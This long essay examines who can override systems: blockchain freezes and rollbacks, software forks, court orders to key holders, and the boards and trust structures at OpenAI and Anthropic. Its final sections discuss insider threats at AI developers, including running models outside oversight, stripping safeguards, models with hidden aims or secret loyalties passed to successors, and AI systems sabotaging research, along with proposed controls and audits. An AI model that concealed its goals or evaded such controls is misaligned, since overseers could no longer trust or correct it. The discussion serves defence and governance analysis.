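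Sui's validators voted on whether to recover the frozen funds. Token holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another. CoinGape reports that the Sui Foundation's stake didn't count. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, according to *Sui community approves on-chain vote to recover funds* (2025). Jakobson explains in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the organisers had planned a week of voting but closed it after two days because the result was clear. The money went into a multi-signature wallet whose keys belonged to Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

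Nobody kept a version of Sui running under the old rules, as Ethereum Classic did for Ethereum. That may mean almost everyone agreed with the change, or that too few people cared about the principle to run a separate blockchain for it. The vote also closed early, which gave dissenters less time to move their stake. Nobody had voted on the freeze itself, which by then had been in force for a week.

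### More freezes, and a rollback

Since then several networks have stopped or rewritten their records after a theft. Cronos, a blockchain closely linked to the exchange Crypto.com, went furthest. On 30 August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a little-traded token about a hundredfold and used it as security to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that validators halted Cronos and restored it to the last block before the attack. The rollback recovered about $111.2 million. The attacker had already moved the other $9.19 million to other blockchains, whose records the Cronos validators couldn't change.

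Unlike the Ethereum fork, this was a real rollback. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, notes that it erased one hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. Someone who had sold a bicycle for Cronos tokens in that time would have lost both the bicycle and the payment.

Flow, another blockchain, had dropped a similar plan the previous December after users and partners objected. *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* describes the replacement, which left the transaction history unchanged but gave an official account powers it doesn't normally have. Validators had to approve those powers, and Flow promised to revoke them afterwards.

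Restarting a halted network can depend on companies that aren't validators. In November 2025, Berachain's validators stopped their network after a flaw put its exchange at risk. They soon had the repaired software, but The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025) reports that the network stayed down because the companies that connect wallets and apps to the blockchain still had to upgrade.

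Sometimes operators have to act before they know whether they are dealing with a thief. In September 2026, someone withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network and left the message "we are whitehats", meaning friendly hackers. White reports in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* that the network halted anyway and its developers asked exchanges to stop accepting its tokens.

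Some tokens have an issuer who can freeze them without anyone else's agreement. After the Binance theft in October 2026, Tether and Circle, which issue tokens worth a dollar each, froze about $1.8 billion of the stolen money within 40 minutes. On the day, White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, had put the frozen sum at $2.4 billion. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Arbitrum's security council later used its emergency powers to recover another $30 million, according to Brooks (2026) in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.

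### Does the right to leave keep controllers honest?

Supporters of forks argue that a controller has little power if users can leave. If Sun could take over Steem but not stop its users from rebuilding it elsewhere, he had bought much less than he thought. On this view, it matters less who holds the upgrade key, because anyone who abuses it will end up running a system with no users.

Open-source software provides some good evidence for this. When Oracle acquired the free office program OpenOffice in 2010, many of its volunteers distrusted the company. That September they copied the code and launched LibreOffice. Oracle kept the name but stopped selling its own version the following April, and most Linux distributions moved to LibreOffice.

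Redis, a popular database program, is an even better example, because the company that controlled it gave way. In March 2024 the company replaced the program's open-source licence with a more restrictive one. Within about a week, developers from Amazon, Google, Oracle and elsewhere had launched a copy called Valkey. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence again. The departures were probably one reason, but the company had others, including the return of the program's original author, who favoured the change.

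How well this works depends on what people can take with them.

| What they want to take | Can they copy it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, if the licence allows it | Hive, LibreOffice and Valkey all began as copies |
| Public records | Yes, and they can edit them | Hive left out Sun's tokens |
| Name and trademark | No | The unaltered Ethereum had to become Ethereum Classic |
| Domain names and websites | No | RubyGems' maintainers could copy the code but not the address people download it from |
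| Hardware | No, its owners decide where to use it | Ethereum Classic had too little mining power to prevent attacks |
| Private data | No | The hospital's patients can't start a second hospital with its records |
| Staff | Only those who want to leave | Steem's elected witnesses went to Hive |
| Claims on money held elsewhere | The record, but not the money | A dollar token exists on both sides of a split, but its issuer has only one dollar |

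The last row has become much more important since 2016. If Ethereum split today, Circle and Tether would have to decide which side's tokens to redeem. Their tokens on the other side would become worthless, along with many of the loans that rely on them. Before Ethereum's 2022 upgrade, when some miners planned to keep the old version going, both companies announced that they would support only the new one. Two companies that can't write Ethereum's rules may therefore have more say over a future split than most of its validators. Model weights are at the other extreme, because anyone who downloads them has the whole model and can run it without permission.

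Leaving is also easier when a person can do it alone. Someone who switches to LibreOffice can still open her old files, whatever her friends use, but switching to a new currency only works if other people accept it.

Suppose a payment network is worth $100 a year to each user if everyone is on it, and proportionally less if some people leave. Its controller introduces a $30 annual fee. Anyone can move to a copy that has no fee, but moving costs $5. If everyone moved, each person would be $25 better off in the first year. But if a share p of the users moves, the copy is worth 100p − 5 to each of them, and the original is worth 100(1 − p) − 30 to each person who stays. Moving is better only if p is more than 37.5%. So if every user expects only a quarter of the others to leave, they will all stay and pay the fee.

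A fee of $60 would lower the threshold to 22.5%, while a fee of $4 wouldn't repay the cost of moving in the first year, even if everyone left together. The threat of a fork therefore protects people better against serious abuse than against petty abuse. The threshold also explains why those who can direct everyone to the same fork matter so much, whether they are a foundation, a large exchange or the developers of the default software. Todd warned that "anyone in a position to create that consensus has significant power" to coerce the rest.

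Blockchain users have one advantage after a split, because they own coins on both sides and can wait to see which does better instead of guessing.

### Root access, or a majority correcting a wrong?

A successful freeze is embarrassing if a network's users were promised that nobody could interfere with their money. Critics say it shows that a few operators had root access all along. White explains in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos was relatively easy to halt because it has few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. Cronos Network (2026) called the halt a "validator-consensus emergency action", which makes it sound like a democratic decision.

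The defenders have a fair point about some cases. A rule that lets a thief keep $162 million because of a mistake in the code isn't obviously better than one that lets the holders of nine-tenths of the stake give it back. Some corrections don't involve theft. In 2025 a bug on the Stellar blockchain restored some accounts with old balances, so someone who should have had 25 tokens might have only 10. Stellar's *Addressing state archival inconsistencies* proposed a vote to correct the balances, and it's hard to see who would want the wrong ones to stand. But the most important validators had already said, when consulted, that they would vote yes, so the decision was largely made before the vote.

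The two readings can be partly reconciled. A large majority shows how many people agreed this time, but a designer should look at how many would be needed next time. Tether can freeze its tokens alone. Freezing an account on Sui takes just over a third of the stake, even if 90% happens to approve, and on Cronos it may take only Crypto.com and a few others. Whoever can freeze a thief's account can also freeze a journalist's, so a government that wants a journalist's account frozen has to persuade or compel only the smallest group able to do it.

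A refusal is better evidence that participants are independent than unanimous agreement is. Bitcoin's users refused to follow most of the miners, and Flow's partners stopped a rollback that its leaders wanted. Nobody has seen Cronos's validators refuse a request from Crypto.com, so their agreement in August is weak evidence that they could.

Participants who want to keep the power to freeze accounts and move the money in them can at least separate the two, as Sui's voting rules partly do. A small group could quickly freeze an account for a few days, and the freeze would lapse unless a much larger group renewed it. Moving the money would require that larger group, a public vote that runs its full length, and enough notice for objectors to withdraw. The freeze has to be quick and reversible because operators may have to decide before they know whether they are stopping a thief or a rescuer,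 as they did in the Liquid withdrawal.

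## Owners, boards and courts

Employers and courts can put pressure on the people who hold the keys. Someone can buy the organisation they work for, as Sun bought the company behind Steemit, or reorganise it, as Ruby Central did. A court can order key holders to act, and fine or jail them if they refuse.

Courts don't usually order people to do things they can't do. But if a company keeps a key for emergencies, a court can order the company to use it or hand it over. This happened to Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, in 2013, when US investigators wanted data about one customer, evidently Snowden. A judge ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected every customer's connection. He first supplied it on paper, in type too small to read. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, and he then closed the service. An appeals court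 upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison hadn't raised his objections in time.

### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a US magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, two months earlier.

The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed longer and longer waits between guesses. Pym ordered Apple to supply software that removed both protections and accepted guesses from a computer. The phone reportedly had a four-digit passcode and needed about 80 milliseconds to check each guess. A computer could therefore have tried all 10,000 possible passcodes in under 14 minutes.

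The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only software signed by Apple. In a March filing, the government's lawyers noted they could have demanded Apple's source code and signing key instead, and cited the Lavabit case.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets judges issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help investigators record which numbers a suspect dialled. Apple replied that helping with existing equipment was very different from inventing a way to defeat its own security, which it said would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It also argued that forcing it to write and sign code violated its right to free speech, and that other prosecutors would soon demand the same help with more phones. The government answered that the software would work on only one phone and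 need never leave Apple's premises.

It's still unclear whether a US court can make a company write and sign weakened software. The day before the hearing, the FBI said that somebody else might be able to open the phone. A week later the FBI had succeeded, and the judge cancelled the order at the government's request. In February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar order in a drug case, but his decision didn't bind other courts.

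Apple couldn't claim in 2016 that it was unable to comply with the court order, because it had the signing key. It could make that claim if a court ordered it to lift the ten-guess limit on its password-recovery modules, because it has destroyed the cards needed to do so. But a government can also press a company to change what it offers in future. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to create a way into backups that Apple couldn't decrypt. Apple responded by no longer offering such backups to new British customers.

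### An order to use an upgrade key

In the Oasis case, the key holders obeyed. In February 2022 a thief stole about $320 million in ether from the Wormhole bridge. Jump Crypto, the trading firm behind Wormhole, replaced the money. Almost a year later the thief used a website called Oasis to put some of the stolen funds into vaults at Maker, a lending service. The thief also switched on an Oasis feature that could automatically sell assets if prices fell.

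To do this, the feature needed permission to manage the thief's vaults. It ran on an upgradeable contract, and any four of 12 key holders could replace the code.

On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. The key holders temporarily added an outside party to their multi-signature account, and new code moved the contents of the thief's vaults to vaults the party controlled. Blockworks traced the transactions and valued the assets at about $225 million. Roughly $140 million was left after the thief's loans were repaid.

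Oasis said that friendly hackers had shown it only five days earlier that its key holders could do this. It also stressed that users' assets had never been at risk from any "unauthorised party". That may be true, but users had probably not expected that an English judge could authorise access to their assets.

The court doesn't seem to have published its reasons, so it is hard to predict from this case when another judge would make such an order. The case also didn't test what happens when key holders refuse, and it didn't affect Maker's own contracts. If the thief had left the automatic feature off, Oasis would have had no permission it could use.

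With a 4-of-12 scheme, a designer could limit each country to three holders, so that no country's courts could directly compel enough of them. This helps only if the holders also have different employers, because a court can order a company to instruct its staff abroad. Spreading the holders out would also hinder theft victims who have a good claim.

In a related case, English courts considered whether developers without any such key must write new code to help someone recover money. A company owned by Craig Wright, who claimed to be Bitcoin's founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, said hackers had deleted its keys to about 111,000 bitcoins. It sued 16 developers to make them restore its access. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2022, but the Court of Appeal ruled in February 2023 that the question should go to trial. The company dropped the case before trial, after another judge ruled in 2024 that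 Wright was not Nakamoto. Even if the company had won, the developers couldn't have made anyone run the new software.

### Contracts that nobody can own

Tornado Cash, the mixing service whose token vote an attacker captured in 2023, shows what can happen when no one holds a controlling key. A customer pays a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new account. A zero-knowledge proof shows that she made one of the deposits, but not which one. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main pools, after a ceremony in which more than a thousand volunteers helped set up the cryptography.

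In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money North Korean hackers had stolen. Six users sued, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. They lost in the district court but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit in November 2024.

The law lets the president block *property* in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The appeals court held that something is property only if someone can own it, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools, so they were not property. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that the pools were contracts or services, because there was no person to make an agreement or do any work. It noted that North Korean hackers could keep using the pools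 whatever the Treasury did.

The judges interpreted one statute. They didn't rule that software is beyond the law, or that Congress couldn't pass a new law for cases like this. Their decision didn't cover contracts that somebody could still change, so the result might have been different if someone had held an upgrade key. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the district court declared them unlawful the following month.

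The developers fared much worse. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges rejected the argument that he couldn't control what users did, reasoning that Tornado Cash worked exactly as he and his co-founders had designed it. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his case.

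American prosecutors charged another founder, Roman Storm. They pointed to the parts of the business that the founders still ran, such as the website most customers used. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions.

Giving up the upgrade key therefore protected the pools but not the people who built them. A developer who plans to destroy a key should do it long before any dispute arises, because destroying one after receiving a court order, or to obstruct an investigation, may be a crime.

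### The OpenAI board's five days

Companies can also try to restrain themselves by giving a board or trust power over the people in charge. The best-known test of this came in November 2023 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

At that time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors owed their loyalty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors could not vote for directors, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

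On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave few details. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, lost his position as chair and resigned from the company.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned four days after losing his job, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

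The board had every legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled it. But the directors couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and almost everything needed to rebuild the company was about to be available elsewhere. Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's job offer also removed the usual risk of leaving first, and unhappy employees could see from the signatures on the letter that enough colleagues would come along. The staff were in effect threatening a fork, with the unusual advantage that they could take most of the system with them.

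The employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the deal looked likely to collapse if Altman did not return. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves, but they had little to offer employees who stood to lose so much money.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

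Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they may find it hard to act against the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote there.

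### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between its founders and a trust.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the listing, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
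| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A holders' votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are siblings, so the seven aren't entirely independent of one another.

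The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders elect the other three through the general vote, which they control. The trust can have five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 it had four: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

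Trustees have less direct power than their four board seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the filing they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If they dislike a decision, they can advise the company or replace directors, and the new directors can then try to change it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) claims that the trust can stop company decisions, but this is hard to take literally given those limits.

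The right to choose most of the directors also gives less control while a seat is empty. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now in the majority. By 7 October they were no longer a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), counted three of them, three other directors and a vacancy. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the vacancy.

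The trust gained some influence over safety reviews in April 2026, when Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models (Anthropic, 2026). The trust may now ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. These powers could help the trustees discover a problem, but don't let them halt a model's training or release. The powers also come from a policy that Anthropic wrote and revised three times between February and May 2026.

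### Changing the trust

A trust's power to check the founders is limited by the rules for changing the trust. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. It described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

The trust agreement isn't public, so the details have been hard to establish. Loops found that before the listing, turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders, so the power to override the trustees presumably came from the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

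If he is right, Anthropic's employees could defeat its trust by voting, much as OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since a trust can make mistakes and employees may be better placed than outsiders to notice them. Still, a trust like this can't be relied on to restrain a founder who is popular with employees, although it would do more to restrain one who had lost their support.

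Control can also shift through new appointments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Before choosing a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Notice gives the company a chance to object but not a veto. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker.

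KSL reports that Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. If someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquires the trust's share, the directors will still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Investors with no votes may still have influence. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Contracts give suppliers a say in when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, and it still did a great deal to bring Altman back.

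### Who can say no?

It's difficult to judge from a company's charter whether anybody would really stop a dangerous project. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test for this. They ask AI companies who inside can stop a decision, who outside can do so, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer must contain four things:

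- **A named person** who owns the decision and can be asked about it afterwards. A committee or a job title doesn't count.
- **A date** when the arrangement came into force, or when it will.
- **A number** that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop** that somebody has used, or tested with independent observers, or else an admission that neither has happened.

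Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer counting changed decisions to counting stops, because frequent stops could mean either that supervisors are alert or that the company's earlier checks are poor. They insist on a test because an unused power may not work. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

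Applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, the test gives these results:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Kolter chairs the committee that can halt it. | Frazier found no clear statement in the prospectus of who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. |
| Date | October 2025, for the committee's power to halt a release | April 2026, for the trust's powers over outside reviews, which don't include a stop |
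| Number | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Used or tested stop | The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which lasted four days. The committee doesn't seem to have announced a halt or a test. | The trust doesn't seem to have announced a stop or a test. |

OpenAI comes closer on paper, because its committee has explicit power to halt a release, but neither company passes. Both have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that a bank's supervisor has independent funding and can order the bank to act, while an evaluator can only inspect and warn. As far as they could see in October, no AI laboratory had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything.

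A company could pass the test even if its chief executive held all the power. A chief executive who had once delayed a launch could supply a name, a date, a number and a stop. The answers therefore need to cover someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

An outsider who can only halt a release can't use that power to take over the company, so giving it to one person needn't conflict with the usual advice to divide power among several. A rival or government could still bribe or compel her to cause expensive delays, so the halt should lapse unless a larger group renews it, as with a blockchain freeze.

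The named person also has to be the one who decides. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) deals with decisions that companies might leave to AI agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for some decisions as AI takes over more of its research, but has not said which ones. The paper recommends that companies disclose how the people who approve these decisions form their own judgment. Otherwise someone might sign whatever the AI recommends, and the record would still name that person as the one who decided.

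Either company could improve its result most easily by running a drill. OpenAI's committee could order a halt to a planned release while outsiders watch, then publish how long the staff took to obey. Anthropic would first have to decide who could give the order.

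## Dividing control inside an AI developer

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, but an employee who already has a copy can use it anyway. A developer therefore also has to limit what its own people can do with unreleased models.

Suppose one person had root access to everything at a company that trains the most capable models. She could:

- copy the model weights and run the model on other computers, where her colleagues couldn't watch her or switch it off
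- run a version without safeguards, which would help with requests that the public version refuses
- alter what the next model is trained to do
- give the next model a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim of serving one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's.

Stolen weights give the thief a powerful tool, but a secret loyalty could do more damage because customers, government departments and perhaps armies would install the model themselves. Forethought compares such a model to a human spy. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models without any other human knowing. Researchers have built experimental models that hide their real aims until they can act on them, though nobody has publicly shown that a company's released model has a secret loyalty.

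Forethought considers senior executives the most dangerous insiders, because they may have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. But in the best-known public case, the company blamed its employees.

### Changing what Grok was told

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reads a set of written instructions before it answers. In February 2025, users found that these included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone. The company removed it.

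Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

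Instructions are the easiest part of an AI system to change, since they are ordinary text and take effect immediately. Users noticed the May change to Grok's instructions within hours because it was answering in public. They would probably have taken much longer to notice a subtle change to its training, and xAI couldn't have reversed that by deleting a sentence.

xAI's remedies also have limits. Readers of the published instructions can't tell whether Grok is really using them. And a review by colleagues doesn't help when the company itself makes a bad decision. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, with instructions that included not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people. It didn't suggest that anyone had made this update without permission.

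### What Forethought would divide

Forethought proposes a separate control for each route, plus a test of the whole arrangement.

| What an insider might try | Proposed control | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model without safeguards | Several people must give permission, or staff can reach the model only through a service that logs its use | Nobody can copy the weights and run them elsewhere |
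| Change what a model learns | Separate teams handle separate stages of training, and several people review the code | The teams and reviewers are independent |
| Tamper with the finished weights | Staff hash the weights straight after training and keep the hash in several safe places | Somebody regularly compares the hashes |
| Release a model with a secret loyalty | Outside auditors examine the model and how the company made it | The auditors get enough access |
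| Find a gap between these controls | A team of testers tries to run an unrestricted model and to insert a secret loyalty | The test is realistic |

Developers train versions of their models without safeguards for legitimate reasons, such as testing how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Forethought suggests that they could prepare such a model for a single test and delete it afterwards, rather than keep a general-purpose version.

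That still leaves *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and technical staff do it routinely in ordinary research. A rule that covers only the official unrestricted model therefore misses many others that someone could make in an afternoon. Forethought suggests logging every fine-tuning run or automatically testing the resulting models, but says robust defences need more research.

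A developer could divide training among separate teams, much as a company has separate departments handle orders, deliveries and payments. One team might write the document that describes how the model should behave, another would write general software for turning such documents into training examples, a third would produce the examples, and a fourth would train the model. Forethought expects that an insider on only one team would find it harder to plant a secret loyalty than someone involved in the whole process. It also wants separate human teams to keep control of the stages even after AI can do all the work, because otherwise an executive who commanded all the AI workers could control every stage.

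Code reviewers need the same independence. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a harmful change. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If all three rely on the same AI assistant to flag changes for review, and it misses 40% of harmful changes, a harmful change has at least a 40% chance of getting through.

A hash of the weights shows whether anyone has altered them since the company computed it. It doesn't detect earlier tampering, so a model corrupted during training would still have a valid hash. Storing copies of the hash with several independent people matters because anyone who could change both the weights and the only recorded hash could make them match.

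Audits are meant to catch what happened before the company computed the hash. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only talk to the model failed. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have access to the model's internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, the history of changes to it, and logs of what staff and AI systems did. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, Forethought's second choice is a full audit by an internal team alongside a more limited one by outsiders.

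The experiment shows that access helps. But the auditors knew they were looking for something, and the model's makers weren't trying to protect a plot of their own. Auditors of a real model would need a way to check that the company had given them complete records.

### A leader who removes the controls

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these controls on the way to seizing power, just as the hospital administrator could switch off the two-signature rule. But it gives several reasons to think the controls would still help.

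A leader can't remove all of these controls alone. For example, a government that buys AI can't rewrite the supplier's terms of service by itself, and people who benefit from transparency may fight to keep it. A leader also has no good excuse for scrapping a control that hardly slows anyone down.

Forethought also thinks that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. It imagines a leader who has no plan to seize power until he asks an unrestricted model how best to achieve his goals, and the model suggests doing so. If he had needed three colleagues' permission to use that model, he might never have had the conversation. Finally, today's leaders don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power, so each has a reason to support limits on all of them.

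The argument about opportunity seems right for many leaders, but it offers little reassurance about a determined one. The argument about resistance depends on the company needing its staff. When about 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit in 2023, they could defeat the board because the company couldn't operate without them. A chief executive whose AI systems could do the staff's jobs would have much less to fear from such a letter.

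A company could make a control harder to remove by requiring a delay, as some software does for upgrades. If cancelling the control required 30 days' notice to the board, the staff and an outside evaluator, a leader who wanted to act quickly would have to break the rule openly. The rule wouldn't physically stop the leader, but breaking it would give other people a clear reason to act.

### Anthropic's two-party rule

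In October 2024 Anthropic announced plans to end permanent high-level access to its model weights. It carried them out the following May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule under which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires.

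Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, such a limit makes them slow to steal. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes an hour could leave, a thief would need more than eight days to send them out, which gives the security staff time to notice. The company called its first limits preliminary. Such limits work only against copying over the network, so the company also needs physical security to stop someone from walking out with a disk.

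On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced these protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they were meant to satisfy. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", a term Anthropic defines by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it for a limited time.

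The two-party rule applies to employees with access to the weights. Anthropic introduced it in the same month that it stopped promising strong protection against those employees. The rule may still work well, but the standard doesn't require it to stop a capable employee.

Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the standard was mainly about terrorists using a model to make weapons. It says they were more likely to do this by tricking the public version than by stealing the weights, which relatively few employees could steal anyway. With automated AI research, the company was mostly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work, which doesn't require theft.

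This makes sense for terrorists with no contacts inside the company. It is less convincing for criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, because a gang can hack an employee and use her access, as the Binance thieves did. The second approver helps unless the gang can hack both people or the system that records their approval. When it announced the protections, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

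### A recommendation that covers the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

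The version in force since July 2026 seems to contain the most ambitious statement on insiders that any large developer has published, but only as a recommendation. Anthropic thinks that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require rules on how staff may use models internally, and some combination of divided access, other controls and monitoring to stop people from evading them. These should apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as the most privileged engineers.

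Anthropic's own plan for the same stage is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better internal testing of its safeguards, and reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one outside expert. The plan doesn't include a promise to bind its chief executive. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

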